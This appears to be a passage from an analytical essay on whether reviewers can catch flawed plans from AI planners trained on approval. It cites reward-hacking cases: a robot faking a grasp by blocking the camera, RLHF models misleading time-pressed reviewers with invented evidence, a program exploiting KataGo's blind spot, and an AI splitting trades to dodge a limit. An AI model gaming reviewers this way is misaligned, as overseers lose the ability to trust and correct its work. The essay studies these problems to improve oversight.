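In this model, the planner improves at first because training removes the visible errors, then gets worse while its approval rate keeps rising, even though it never tries to deceive anyone. It gets worse because reviewers reject a tenth of the good plans, perhaps for looking odd, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, and training slowly replaces them with bad plans that always look fine. If reviewers approved every good plan, the share of bad plans would settle at about 5%. The numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated.

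The closest parallel in games to a planner that trains against a fixed panel of reviewers is the program that learned to beat a frozen KataGo. Gleave and colleagues point out that many alignment proposals use one AI system to score another, and that if the scorer has a blind spot, the other system can earn a higher score by exploiting it than by doing its task.

The 2016 thread contains a simple example of the problem. One person suggested a rule blocking any trade above a certain size, and another replied that an AI would split the trade into two smaller ones. A defender of the rule answered that the people in charge would notice. They probably would in that case, because they could look at the trades.

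Christiano accepts the general worry, although he is optimistic about checking. He doubts there is any reward signal we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. He puts more hope in signals that improve along with the system they train. For a planner, that would mean giving the reviewers better AI assistance as the planner improves.

An early case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and the robot learned from their choices. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The trick would have been easy to see from another angle, but the clips showed only one. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

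*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After this training, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

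Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. Its wrong answers came with better-looking evidence, some of it invented, and its faulty programs were more likely to pass people's simple tests. With more time, the reviewers would presumably have caught more of these errors. The result still shows that the selection in the table can happen in practice, and that the analogy with engines fails at its most important point.

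Developers could avoid the problem by training only on real outcomes and using reviewers only as a check. Engines learn this way, and it works for tasks with quick results. The outcome of a ten-year plan arrives too late to train on, so it is tempting to train on reviewers' approval instead.

### How language models and agents fail under expert review

The errors that experts have found in recent systems look rather encouraging for reviewers. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of automatic tests with human review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the projects' tests in about four attempts in ten, but METR judged that none of its solutions was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code, all of which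 an experienced programmer can see. That model is long out of date, and its successors are much stronger.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task and used better judges. The agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers and did all the engineering themselves. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected them in both cases. These judges had already spent a long time on the same questions, so they knew far more than someone reviewing a new plan would. Two cases are also too few to show how often such judges would approve bad work.

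Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way or erratically. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into *bias*, the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes. *Incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

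The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Reviewers can expose erratic errors by running a planner several times. If a planner gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of five attempts is wrong only about 6% of the time. Repetition doesn't expose consistent errors. KataGo's mistake with rings is nearly all bias, so five runs would agree on it. Plans are also harder to compare than answers, since two sound plans for the same goal can look completely different. And knowing that a planner's errors are erratic doesn't tell us whether a reviewer would notice any single mistake.

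Formal proof checking is the closest thing planners have to a tablebase. A program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so it finds gaps that a human referee might miss. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so a person has to catch cases where an AI has given a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

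The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that some types of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. He is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods. A plan made up of such research would be easier to evaluate, and in that way closer to a game of Go than to a corporate strategy.

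AI critics have also helped in practice. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code written by another model (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

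All this evidence, including studies of rejected work, is biased in the same way as a spectator's list of engine blunders, because it counts only the errors that somebody found. Experts in awari thought their best programs were almost perfect until an exact solution showed otherwise, and most plans will never have an exact solution to check them against.

### Observations that would favour each side

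The best test would use tasks with a true answer that the reviewers don't know, such as programs with a thorough set of secret tests. Starting from the same model, researchers would train one planner on the true answers and another on reviewers' approval, then ask reviewers to judge the plans of both. If reviewers caught about the same share of bad plans from each planner, and kept doing so as the planners became more capable, the inference from engines to planners would look sound. If they caught a smaller share from the planner trained on approval, engines would be a poor guide to any planner trained that way. Wen and colleagues' results already suggest this for short tasks.

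Real plans could also provide evidence if organisations recorded what each reviewer thought before the plan went ahead, since flaws are easier to find after a failure. Failures that several reviewers had predicted would support the optimists, while failures of plans that had passed review easily would support Wentworth, particularly if investigators still couldn't find the cause afterwards.

Researchers could also ask planners from different developers the same questions. If the planners made mistakes on different questions, comparing their answers would expose many errors, as Drexler hopes. If they confidently gave the same wrong answers, they would share a blind spot like the one about rings.

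Wentworth has said that his view is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because someone would have to investigate many different products in depth. Testing planners would also take a lot of work, and would be even harder if the planners are better than everyone available to investigate them.
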